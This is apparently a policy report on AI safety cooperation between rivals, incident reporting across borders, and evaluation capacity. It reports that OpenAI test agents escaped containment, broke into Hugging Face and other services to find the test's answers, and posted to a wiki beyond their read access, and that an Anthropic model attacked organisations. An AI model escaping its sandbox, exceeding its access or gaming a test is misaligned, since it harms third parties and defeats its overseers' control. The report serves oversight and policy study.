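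American and Chinese scientists cooperate much more than their governments do. Bucknall and colleagues report that researchers from the two countries write more papers together than those from any other pair of countries. On AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American researchers, though most American work in the field has no foreign co-author. Western and Chinese academics have also met in "track-II" dialogues, unofficial talks where people can try out ideas that their governments are not ready to endorse.

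### Four risks of working with a rival

Rivals have shared sensitive technology when both gained from it. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that stop anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. An accidental Soviet explosion would have endangered Americans too, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

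Bucknall and colleagues ask which AI safety topics have the same two features. They check four areas (verification, protocols, infrastructure and evaluations) for four risks:

- The work could advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere.
- It could help the rival more than it helps the country sharing the work.
- It could expose other secrets, such as weaknesses in a power grid.
- It could give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

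They judge cooperation to be easier on verification research and shared protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations, but they don't conclude that governments should avoid the harder areas. They leave the benefits of each area for later research, which limits what a government can decide from the ranking, since an area with small risks may also be of little use.

Protocols are the simplest case because they mostly record what both sides already know. One of the paper's examples is a common definition of an AI incident and rules on what to report and to whom. The US-China incident channel lacks both, and negotiators could settle them without discussing any particular model. The main danger is political, since governments and companies have often tried to write their own interests into international standards.

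### Testing the argument on verification

Verification means checking a claim that someone has already made. A verifier who receives a model and a dataset, for example, needs to learn only whether the developer trained the model on that dataset, while an evaluator who asks what data the developer used is looking for new information.

Computing power gives a clearer example. Suppose two countries agree that neither will train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations without telling the other. A developer says that it ran 10,000 chips for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, and that each chip can perform at most 10¹⁵ operations a second. The largest possible total is

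10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 8.64 × 10⁶ = 8.64 × 10²⁵,

which is below the limit. An inspector who confirms the number of chips, their type and the running time can therefore confirm that the developer complied. The inspector doesn't need to see the model, the data or how efficiently the developer used the chips, which is often a commercial secret.

The Open Skies Treaty applied the same principle to military sites. It let countries fly over one another's territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution, so each side knew in advance how much the other could see.

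This part of the paper's argument holds up well, but doing the research is safer than applying it. Somebody has to count the chips, and an inspector who walks through a data centre to do so may notice how the owner protects it. A device attached to the chips could also reveal something about the hardware, and a rival that helped design the device might hide a flaw in it that lets the rival cheat later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying people to find flaws. They also point to devices that work independently of the chip's design.

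The tools are also immature. The paper describes methods for verifying computing power as "nascent", and mathematical proofs of how a model will behave as inadequate for language models. Verification may look safe partly because there is not yet much to steal. The risk would rise as the tools became good enough to enforce an agreement, because each side would then have more reason to cheat. Governments should start the joint research early and assess the risks again before installing anything.

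### Testing it on evaluation methods

Evaluations fail some of the four checks partly because a rival can use evaluation techniques to improve its own models. For example, researchers found that telling a language model to think step by step made it much better at many tasks. A good test of weapons knowledge would also give a rival a score to improve in a field where progress is otherwise hard to measure.

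| Risk | Verification research | Evaluation methods |
|---|---|---|
| Advances AI everywhere | Low when it confirms known facts; higher for methods that discover new properties | Mostly indirect, as developers try to raise their scores |
| Helps the rival more | Low if the parties limit what they check | High for techniques that bring out dangerous abilities |
| Exposes other secrets | Moderate, mainly through inspections and chip designs | High for cyber and weapons tests; low for tests of false or biased answers |
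| Gives a chance to do harm | Backdoors in the verification tool | Low for building a dataset together; higher if the rival gets access to models or test systems |

The table suggests that "evaluations" is too broad a category to rank. Two governments could compare tests for false answers in Chinese and English with little risk, and each would gain from the other's knowledge of its own language. They could also study contamination, or work out how many questions a test needs for a difference in scores to be meaningful. A joint exercise on attacking power stations, by contrast, would fail all four checks. The subject of a test and the access it requires predict the danger better than the label "verification" or "evaluation" does.

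It also matters whether the material is already public. Anyone in Beijing can read the Network's July 2026 guidance on automated tests, so an American official who discusses it there gives away nothing new. The official might learn whether Chinese evaluators follow similar rules, which would help both sides interpret each other's published results. Governments can decide topic by topic what to discuss with rivals, as Thurnherr proposed for exchanges among friends, but they should refuse much more readily.

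### Could a channel prevent a misjudgement?

The argument for contact between rivals is that one might otherwise mistake an accident for an attack. Huxiu, citing CNN, describes a near miss in the spring of 2026, during the conflict between the United States and Iran. An analyst at US Special Operations Command used an AI chatbot to examine a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and the chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air and special forces were preparing to board when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. CNN relied on four sources. The Pentagon declined to comment, and a Chinese spokesman said he was not aware of the matter.

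A Huxiu article suggests that this incident led to the channel, but its only evidence is that CNN published the story two days before the talks in New York. Neither government has connected the two events, and the two countries had been discussing an AI dialogue since May.

In this case, a channel between the two governments would not have corrected the chatbot's mistake, since American officers planning to board a Chinese ship had no reason to call Beijing first. But if they had boarded it and found ordinary cargo, a quick and believable explanation through the channel might have kept the dispute from growing.

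Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the two sides can set up such a mechanism before they trust each other, as long as they recognise that they share vulnerabilities. He wants named contacts, emergency procedures and an agreed way to classify incidents, so that officials can establish facts and intentions early. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) makes a related case for regular talks, arguing that officials who already know each other will find it easier to speak in an emergency.

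A rough calculation supports Sun's point about trust but adds a warning. Suppose AI agents running in one country damage a network in the other. Before hearing anything, the victim's government thinks there is a 30% chance that the attack was deliberate. It expects a government to call and explain 80% of the time after an accident. After a deliberate attack, it expects a false explanation 40% of the time. If a call comes, the chance that the attack was deliberate falls to

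0.3 × 0.4 / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 18%.

The call helps even though the caller might be lying. But if the phone stays silent, the same reasoning raises the chance to

0.3 × 0.6 / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 56%.

A channel that people expect to work can make things worse when nobody uses it. This is a concern because earlier lines between the United States and China have a poor record. After American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US officials could not reach Chinese officials. Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore considers the channel well within reach as a confidence-building measure, but questions whether the two sides will use it effectively.

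The calculation also depends on liars calling less often than honest governments. If both called 80% of the time, a call would leave the estimate at 30%. To make the call informative, the caller needs to supply technical evidence that is hard to fake, such as logs of what the agents did or an indicator that the victim can check on its own network. Officials would have to agree in advance on the format of this evidence and how much they could release, because they would not have time to negotiate while a network was failing.

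Harjani also observes that the plan leaves out the private sector. That could slow the channel. If a company's agents cause the damage, the company may understand what happened hours or days before its government does, and diplomats can't explain the accident until someone reports it to them.

### Does dialogue leak advantage or provide cover?

One of sceptics' two objections is that talks reveal useful information to a rival. In July 2026, former US officials defended the renewed US-China dialogue by arguing that it would give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities, as Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. This is a good argument for Americans, but Chinese officials can hear it too, and they have an equal chance to learn about American weaknesses. Both sides may therefore send people who know little or say little.

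How much a government risks by talking to a rival depends on the topic. On 8 September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. China called the accusation groundless. If it is true, the firms got the answers by using the models, so cancelling government talks would not have stopped them. The accusation is a good reason to refuse talks about how American models work, but a weak reason to refuse to agree on a definition of an incident or set up an emergency phone number.

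The other objection is that dialogue lets both governments look responsible while they continue to race. Harjani expects the channel to change little about the competition, and Bessent described the agreement on military AI as separate from it. American officials tightened controls on advanced chip exports to China in the same week as the Shenzhen talks. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that the September summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought its working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

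The two governments promised to talk and to set up an emergency line, which rivals can do while competing hard, as Washington and Moscow did with nuclear weapons. The charge that the talks are cover would be stronger if the governments had promised to slow down. The better test is whether they complete the simple steps of naming the officials who will answer, agreeing on a few examples of incidents that require a call, and holding a practice exercise. These would take little effort and reveal no secrets about either side's models. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December 2026. If they announce more general principles there and still have no agreed list of incidents, the sceptics will have the stronger argument.

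## How do governments learn of AI incidents in other countries?

The United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents but haven't said which incidents it will cover. Most governments have no such agreement and learn of AI incidents abroad from the press or the company responsible, and occasionally from a regulator that has received a formal report. When AI agents under test broke into outside companies' systems in the summer of 2026, the earliest publicly known notice to any authority was a police report from one of the victims.

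### What a report must contain to be useful abroad

An official who reads about an incident in another country has to decide whether anyone at home is in danger. That requires knowing what happened, which model caused it, how severe the harm was and who else is exposed. The last is the hardest to supply, because a developer may know its customers but not who runs the software that its agents attacked.

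Two notices from July 2026 show why it matters whether an incident report identifies the AI model involved. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion that an autonomous AI system had carried out from start to finish. The company said what kinds of data the intruder had reached and advised users to replace their access tokens, but it did not know which model had been used. A foreign cyber agency could pass on the advice, but it had no developer to ask about other victims. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the models were its own. A week after that, it added that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services.

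The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI signed in 2025, lists what a developer should report about an incident. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the first report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved, the evidence of the model's role, the developer's response and any action it recommends to the authorities. A root cause analysis can follow. The list has no separate entry for other organisations or countries that may be exposed. A developer could mention them in its recommendations, but might leave them out if it is in a hurry.

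### Why counts of incidents don't match

Governments and researchers define "incident" differently. The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) defines an incident as an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm, and calls an event that could plausibly lead to harm a "hazard". *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses "incident" for both. If an AI agent escapes from a test and staff stop it before it harms anyone, the event would be an incident under Wei and Heim's definition but not under the OECD's.

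The EU's AI Act sets a higher threshold. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024), a "serious incident" must lead to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. China's rules have a different purpose. The Future of Life Institute (2025) describes duties to report unlawful content and users' misuse to the authorities, so a count of China's reports would mostly reflect problems with content.

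The OECD's public incident monitor classed the Hugging Face break-in as an incident on the ground that it disrupted critical infrastructure (*OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face*, 2026). Under European law, the disruption would also have to be irreversible, which would be hard to show because Hugging Face had rebuilt the affected machines by the time it published its notice.

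The totals are no easier to compare. The OECD monitor has two entries for this one episode. OpenAI filed a report on it in Brussels but did not report two other episodes involving its agents, according to Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026). A ministry could not work out from either source how often AI agents enter outside systems.

Governments could keep their own thresholds for what counts as an incident and still compare reports if everyone recorded the same facts. If each report stated whether anyone was harmed, who they were, and whether the harm was reversible, each government could apply its own definition to the same event.

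### Who reports, and who gets to read it

The OECD's monitor uses AI to summarise and classify news stories about incidents, so nobody has to file a report. This makes it quick and open to every government. It had an entry dated 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. But the monitor can't alert anyone to an incident before the press reports it, and it can magnify mistakes. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026), the monitor's second entry on the incident, describes breaches of four platforms besides Hugging Face. OpenAI had said that its agents used four individual accounts, two of which they only read, and that it had seen no evidence of wider effects on the services. An official relying on the entry might think that four more companies had suffered a break-in like Hugging Face's. The OECD warns that the entries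 do not represent its official views.

The OECD has also designed a common form for reporting incidents. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, from February 2025, sets out 29 criteria that countries can adapt to their own laws. In draft guidance on a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, the European Commission (2025) said it would align with the OECD framework wherever possible. This would make reports easier to compare, but the framework does not oblige governments to share them with each other.

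The G7's Hiroshima process, through which seven rich democracies agreed on principles for developers of advanced AI, also has a reporting framework. OECD's *Common Reporting Framework of AI Incidents* describes it as voluntary and meant to make developers' risk measures comparable. Companies explain how they manage risk in general, so a developer could answer every question honestly without mentioning a break-in the week before.

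Only the EU's system obliges developers of general-purpose models to report particular events to an authority outside their own country. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, which Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, reproduces, providers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". They must also tell national authorities where appropriate. The Code of Practice turns this into deadlines:

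- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- ten days for a death; and
- fifteen days for other serious harm.

The reporting period starts when the developer learns that its model played a part in the incident. The developer then updates its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The Commission issued a template for these reports in November 2025, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025).

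Governments outside the EU have no right to see the reports. Under Article 78 of the Act, as given on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Commission and member states may exchange confidential information with foreign regulators only if the exchange is necessary and an agreement guarantees confidentiality.

| System | Who reports | To whom | How fast | Do other governments see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
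| OECD monitor | Nobody; it draws on news stories | The public | Soon after the press | Yes, but they learn only what journalists knew |
| OECD common framework | Depends on each country's rules | Depends on each country's rules | Each country decides | Only if the country that receives a report shares it |
| G7 Hiroshima framework | Developers, voluntarily | The OECD, which publishes the answers | No deadline linked to incidents | Yes, but the answers describe general practice |
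| EU duty | Providers of the most capable models | The AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | 2 to 15 days under the Code | Some EU authorities may; others need a confidentiality agreement |

Developers had promised little beyond this before the summer of 2026. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute looked for reporting frameworks for serious incidents at five leading Western developers and found none. Anthropic had promised to tell the US government when a model needed stronger protection, and Google DeepMind aimed to share information about severe unmitigated risks, but both promises concerned a model's capabilities rather than incidents that had already happened. Several developers had also agreed to warn one another of threats and vulnerabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Governments are not party to that agreement, and it is unclear how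 the developers use it.

### Summer 2026: who told whom, and when

The best-documented case is the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which had escaped from an isolated test of hacking ability and were looking for the test's answers. OpenAI gives most of the dates in its technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An internal team noticed an agent using the internet without permission | OpenAI |
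| 27 June | A security tool raised an alarm; staff decided that the test could continue | OpenAI |
| 6 July | OpenAI reported a flaw that its agents had exploited | A software supplier |
| 11–13 July | The agents broke into parts of Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intruder but not its origin |
| 16 July | Hugging Face published its notice, having told law enforcement | The public |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data | Neither company knew of the link |
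| 20 July | OpenAI found evidence of the link | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI named its models | The public |

The police therefore heard about the attack from the victim before the developer knew it was responsible. Hugging Face did not say which agencies it had told, or in which country, and the public record does not show whether those agencies warned anyone abroad.

On 31 July, an official told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed the Commission of their incidents before these became public, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. If that is right, OpenAI must have told the Commission on 20 or 21 July, because the company did not know of the link any earlier. That would be well within the Code's five days. But neither side has published the date, and an informal warning is different from the formal report that OpenAI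 also filed.

Anthropic's case is harder to reconstruct. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one of the company's Claude models reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The official's remark indicates that Anthropic notified Brussels before announcing the incident publicly, but nobody has said how long before.

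It is also unknown whether OpenAI told the US government before 21 July, or whether the Commission told EU members, Britain or anyone else. OpenAI's account of its initial response describes its dealings with Hugging Face, a software supplier and outside advisers but mentions no government. This is only weak evidence that OpenAI told no government, because the account also leaves out the Commission.

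The Commission had the strongest legal claim of any regulator to a report, but it still lacked important facts almost three months after OpenAI's announcement. In October it sent both companies requests for information, and according to Stanciuc it wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the US Federal Trade Commission also demanded documents from both companies that month.

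### Two incidents that outsiders revealed

Governments learned much later of two earlier OpenAI episodes, which both happened in May and were made public in September. In one, thousands of agents took over a wiki, a website that its users can edit, belonging to German software developers. The agents had permission to read it but found a way to post, and left about 18,000 messages, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). In the other, independent security researchers concluded that agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software library, and tried to exploit a weakness there. OpenAI said its agents had used the library for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the attempt.

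Outsiders can't easily tell which of these events OpenAI reported. When journalists asked about the German wiki on 7 September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) took this to mean a report on the wiki and argued that the company had gone further than the law required. Euractiv later wrote that OpenAI had reported only the Hugging Face break-in. The spokesman may have been referring to that earlier report, in which case the wiki is not an example of a company reporting more than it had to. A public register with one line for each report received would have prevented the confusion without revealing anything sensitive.

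### Did OpenAI have to tell Brussels?

Lawyers disagree about whether the EU duty covers accidents during testing. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the break-in probably falls outside the duty, because the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that OpenAI had to report this incident but that developers might not have to report future ones.

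Whether the Act required a report depends largely on which model acted. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, points out that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the break-in, was already available in Europe, so its provider had duties under the Act. But OpenAI says that an internal research model, which it never meant to release, did much of the damage. If that model had acted alone, the case for a duty to report would have been much weaker. Developers often test their most capable models before anyone outside can use them, so the exemption applies most to the models that governments otherwise know least about.

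The Code commits its signatories to report serious incidents throughout a model's lifecycle, which seems to include testing. But the Code is a voluntary way of complying with the Act, and a company could argue that it creates no obligation where the Act does not apply. The EU could settle the matter by basing the duty to report on an incident's effects, since an agent that enters someone else's system does the owner the same harm whether or not the model is for sale.

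Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg, reports that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them in December or January. The Commission has had the power to fine providers up to 3% of yearly sales since 2 August 2026. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. That would be a different breach from failing to report, so a ruling might leave the limits of the reporting duty unclear.

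### Which system could have carried a warning?

A warning would have helped Hugging Face most before 11 July. By then, OpenAI's staff had seen agents use the internet without permission and take control of internal software, but no system required them to tell a government. These were near misses, which Hennis notes the AI Act does not mention. Under the Code, a developer may have to reassess its risks after a near miss, and the near miss can appear in a later report on a serious incident, but the developer does not have to report it separately. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

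From 20 July, a warning from an American company could reach a European regulator through the EU duty, and one apparently did through something similar. The OECD monitor repeated the news once it was public, and the G7 framework had no role. The Five Eyes countries could have warned one another, but the US and China had not yet even agreed in writing to set up their channel. The signatories of the Paris Declaration have since promised rapid alerts, including about "precursor signals of serious harm" in the Government of the Netherlands' text, which could cover an alarm like the one in June.

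A faster government warning after 20 July would probably have changed little. Hugging Face had already contained the intrusion, OpenAI was contacting the other services directly, and the agents had only been trying to get the answers to a test. A similar delay would matter far more if agents were attacking many organisations at once, because the developer and the first victim could not contact everyone in danger.

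### The nuclear precedent

The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. Two days later, workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout, before the Soviet Union had announced the accident. That September, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It requires a state to give notice when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that has crossed or may cross a border and could affect another state's safety.

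The state must notify countries that may be affected, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body that passes the information on. It must do this "forthwith" and give the accident's nature, time and exact location. It then sends further details as they become available, including the assumed or established cause, the character of the release, the weather and any protective measures. States also name contact points that can receive a warning at any hour.

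Several of these features would suit AI. A government doesn't have to know the cause of an accident before giving notice, so it cannot use a long investigation as a reason to stay silent. The list of facts to report is short, and governments know whom to contact. The Convention also lets states voluntarily report accidents with nuclear weapons, which might be a model for military AI.

The comparison with nuclear accidents is weaker on detection. Fallout crosses borders and other countries can measure it, so a state that hides a large accident is likely to be caught. An AI incident may leave no trace outside the computers involved. Hugging Face found an intruder, but identifying the model required OpenAI's logs. A foreign government has no equivalent of a radiation detector to check whether a developer has lost control of an agent.

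Governments also have less access to evidence about AI incidents than about nuclear ones. They license reactors, and their inspectors can generally demand a plant's records. AI developers hold the logs and the models, so a state bound by an AI convention could report only what companies had told it. An international duty to notify would therefore need domestic rules requiring developers to report incidents to their governments. The EU has such rules, and in October 2026 the United States announced a reporting requirement for security incidents, but many countries have neither the rules nor a developer to apply them to.

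Identifying the countries affected is also harder for an AI incident than for a nuclear accident. Wind and rain limit which countries a radioactive cloud reaches, but an agent can contact servers on several continents within minutes, and the servers' owners may not know where the machines are. Sharing details is riskier too. A government can safely tell other states how much caesium a reactor released, but a full account of how an agent broke into a network could help someone repeat the attack.

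### A legal duty or a confidential scheme?

A legal duty to report should bring in the reports that companies would rather not make. But companies decide for themselves whether an event meets the threshold, and Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly.

Suppose a company's loss from reporting a doubtful case, in time and extra scrutiny, is 10 units, and its loss from getting caught after staying silent is 100. A company that considers only these losses will report if it thinks the chance of discovery is above 10%. After a reactor accident, that chance is high. If an agent has misused an obscure website, the company might put it at 5%. The expected loss from silence is then 5, half the loss from reporting. A regulator could double the penalty, but at a 5% chance of discovery this would only make the two losses equal. It could also make discovery more likely,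 through inspections and protection for whistleblowers, or reduce the loss from reporting. If confidentiality cut that loss to 2, with the penalty still at 100, the company would report whenever the chance of discovery was above 2%.

Aviation has tried the last approach. Since 1976 American pilots and other aviation workers have been able to send confidential reports of their own mistakes to NASA, the space agency, which removes their names and looks for common hazards. Pilots have a reason to trust NASA because it cannot punish anyone. The aviation regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly.

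AI developers would get less protection from such a scheme because there are so few of them. If a report described an unreleased model breaking out of a large hacking test, readers could probably guess which company built it. Individual employees might benefit more, since hundreds of people may know about an event and any of them could have reported it. A voluntary scheme would also fail in the worst cases, because those are the ones a company has most to lose by reporting.

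The Commission already tries to make reporting less risky for companies by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. But the Commission also enforces the rules. If it investigates the two companies that informed it early, another developer's lawyers may advise waiting to report. The Commission should still investigate, because early notice should not excuse careless testing, but it could treat prompt reporting as a reason to reduce a fine and let a body that cannot impose fines handle near misses.

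*AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025) proposes combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting, and the summer's events support this approach. Hugging Face found the intrusion, OpenAI identified the model, and independent researchers revealed the RubyGems episode. A mandatory system for developers alone would have missed some of this. A sensible system would impose a legal duty to report, with a short deadline, when an agent affects anyone outside the company. It would also include a confidential channel for near misses and an open one for victims and researchers. National AI institutes without regulatory powers, such as Britain's, could run the confidential channel.

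Other countries will benefit only if the authority that receives a report has to share some of it. Article 78 permits the Commission to share information under certain conditions but does not require it to. A rule modelled on the nuclear convention could require the authority to send a short notice within a day to a named contact in every country where the same danger might exist. In the notice, the authority would describe what had happened, which model was responsible, how severe the harm was and who might be exposed, and identify anything still unknown. The method of attack could be disclosed only to the few people who need it to repair the damage.

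## Does sharing help countries that cannot yet test advanced AI themselves?

A government that received such a notice would still have to check whether its own services were in danger, and it might have nobody who could do so. *Evaluation capacity* is the staff, computing power, model access, tools and lasting funding that a country needs to run and repeat its own tests. Taking part in someone else's test requires much less. A few fluent speakers can do valuable work with a spreadsheet of a model's answers, but when the next model comes out, they have to wait for someone to send them its answers.

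*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan and colleagues, November 2026) examines this difference using public documents on twelve African evaluation projects and on the role of every member institute in the Network's three joint exercises.

### Four questions about control

The study has four dimensions:

- *Power* has two parts. Design authority means deciding which harms, tasks and scoring rules to use. Infrastructure authority means controlling the computing, data, funding and model access.
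- *Access* covers the terms on which others supply those resources, such as how long they last and whether the evaluators run the model themselves.
- *Adequacy* is whether the test is rigorous and suits the place it is meant to inform.
- *Independence* is whether evaluators can choose what to test, publish the results and keep going without anyone else's approval.

A team can design its own AI test and still depend on AI companies to run it. Masakhane, a community of African language researchers, designed a test called Uhura in six African languages. The researchers chose what to ask, but they ran the test through OpenAI's and Anthropic's online services, partly on free credits from OpenAI, so the companies could have ended the work at any time.

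Computing power was not always the obstacle. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, needed only about 20 hours on high-end processors for a study of speech recognition. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, that would cost about $60. In another project, hospitals in five African countries supplied ultrasound scans to a team in Barcelona, which used a single consumer-grade graphics card. The hospitals had no recorded part in the design or analysis.

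Only two of the twelve projects, Sunbird's and a South African one that labelled tweets in five languages, reached the study's highest level of independence. In both, African teams controlled the design and the resources. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this link between control and independence is partly a matter of definition, but they say the cases add something because control of the design alone never raised a team above "partial" independence. That also follows from their definitions, since they define partial independence as controlling the design while depending on resources that someone else can withdraw. The more useful finding is that few projects had a secure position, even though some needed little equipment.

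### Which institutes ran the models

For the joint exercises, Adan and colleagues made one record for each institute in each exercise. Ten members and three exercises would give 30 records, but the United States missed the third exercise, which leaves 29. Seven of these are nearly empty because the report on the 2024 pilot names only the three institutes that led it. The other 22 produce these totals, counted out of the exercises in which each institute had a recorded role:

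| Institutes | Ran models | Led all or part | Led or designed new parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and Singapore (each) | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Australia | 2 of 2 | Never | 2 of 2 |
| Japan and the United States (each) | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| France | 1 of 2 | Never | 2 of 2 |
| South Korea | 1 of 2 | Never | 1 of 2 |
| EU AI Office | 1 of 2 | Never | Never |
| Kenya | Never | Never | 1 of 2 |
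| Canada | Never | Never | Never |

Institutes ran models all eight times they led all or part of an exercise, which is unsurprising because whoever writes a test usually has the equipment set up to run it. They ran models in only five of the 14 cases where they took part without leading.

More institutes were starting to run models themselves, though. Of the seven that took part in the second exercise without leading it, only Australia's did. In the third exercise, five months later, four out of seven did. That is evidence against a fixed hierarchy, but Kenya and Canada were not among the four.

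### Kenya's growing role, and Canada's similar one

In the February 2025 exercise, Kenyan staff graded the models' Kiswahili replies, which Singapore's institute had collected, and wrote the analysis. By July they were designing tests and had built ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, along with the simulated tools for them. Of the other institutes that were not leading, only France's added new tasks. The Kenyan staff also translated and graded material and helped read the records of the hacking tests.

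But Singapore ran the Kenyan tasks on its own testing platform, Moonshot, and scored them under its own rules. Four institutes contributed substantially to designing this exercise without leading it, and Kenya's is the only one with no record of running a model. According to Adan and colleagues, the Kenyan institute has a permanent evaluation team and a multi-year mandate, but the public record shows no dedicated computing.

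Kenya still gained a good deal. Its staff put risks from their own region into an international test, and they practised building tasks, a skill that the Network's July 2026 guidance does not teach. The record doesn't show whether they could now run those ten tasks again.

Canada is the main reason not to attribute all this to poverty. It is a rich country, and its institute could presumably have run the tests if it had wanted to, but there is no record of it running models either. The institute translated and graded Cantonese and Farsi, wrote the analyses and read hacking records. Its recorded part in the design was smaller than Kenya's because it added no new tasks.

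The study cannot settle whether either country wanted to. Adan and colleagues relied on published reports, which may describe the leading institutes' work more fully than their partners'. "Not documented" therefore means only that the reports do not mention something, so Kenyan staff may still have run models. Canada, and possibly Kenya, may have agreed to specialise in languages. Two of the three joint exercises also appear among the twelve African cases, so the two halves of the study are not fully independent evidence. Adan and colleagues plan to interview participants about how the institutes divided the work, which would help more than reading further documents.

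### Why everyone needs graders who speak Kiswahili

In the third exercise, the judge models were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. No Indian institution belongs to the Network, so Telugu and Hindi had no home institute to represent them. Adan and colleagues observe that the people best placed to notice the judges' mistakes had the least control over the judges. They do not say that this caused the mistakes, and it probably didn't, since a judge model that handles Telugu poorly will do so no matter who runs it.

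The errors matter outside Kenya and India because a user can write to a model in any language. Someone in Manchester can put a harmful request through translation software and send it in Kiswahili. Safeguards are often weaker in languages like Kiswahili. *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary by the UN innovation network UNIN, reports that the UN panel repeated this point in its November 2026 brief. An institute that tests only in English may therefore overestimate how well a model's safeguards protect its own country's citizens.

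Correcting the judges takes more human grading than a quick check. Suppose a judge wrongly passes 20% of Kiswahili replies and wrongly fails 10%, which makes the model's pass rate 10 points too high. To estimate that error, an institute asks people to regrade *n* of the replies. The 95% margin on the estimate is

1.96 × √((0.3 − 0.1²) / *n*).

With 100 replies, the margin is about 10.6 points, so the institute could not be confident that there was any error. With 450, it falls to 5 points. Checking 450 replies at three minutes each would take one fluent speaker about 22 hours, or three working days, and more computing power in Singapore would not replace that person's work.

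### Free software, and what it leaves out

Open testing software, such as Singapore's Moonshot and Britain's Inspect, is probably the most useful thing the richer institutes have given to new ones. But in the joint exercises, Singapore was the recorded user of Moonshot, even when the tasks were Kenyan. Cavanaugh and Camilleri's evidence that others have adopted British tools is about AI safety non-profits. Neither case shows that the software has enabled a government to run tests it could not run before.

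The software also lacks suitable test questions. AI Verify Foundation, a Singaporean body that promotes AI testing, warns users that the right test data isn't readily available and that people have to help create it. Like the Network, it wants users to check judge models against human graders. A new institute that skipped both steps could produce impressive charts from a test that measured very little.

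Someone also has to pay for the model's answers. Companies usually charge by the token, a fragment of text, and models often need more tokens for a sentence in a language that was rare in their training data. If Kiswahili takes twice as many tokens as English, the same test costs twice as much. A Kenyan institute must also exchange shillings for dollars to pay the bill.

Research credits can cover the cost for a while. Adan and colleagues reviewed the programmes that African projects had used and found none that offered long-term access with automatic renewal. OpenAI, for example, decides on each new application at its own discretion. IrokoBench, a test in 17 African languages, combined five short-term sources of support. A team that relies on such credits may run out just before the release of a model it needs to examine, and it has a reason to avoid embarrassing the company that supplies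 them.

### Advice for evaluators with little money

The French institute advises testers to start from the decision a test will inform and to run light tests first. Of the help on offer, this advice best suits a small team. According to the AI Security Institute, the French institute also recommends stating the limits of the work in any report.

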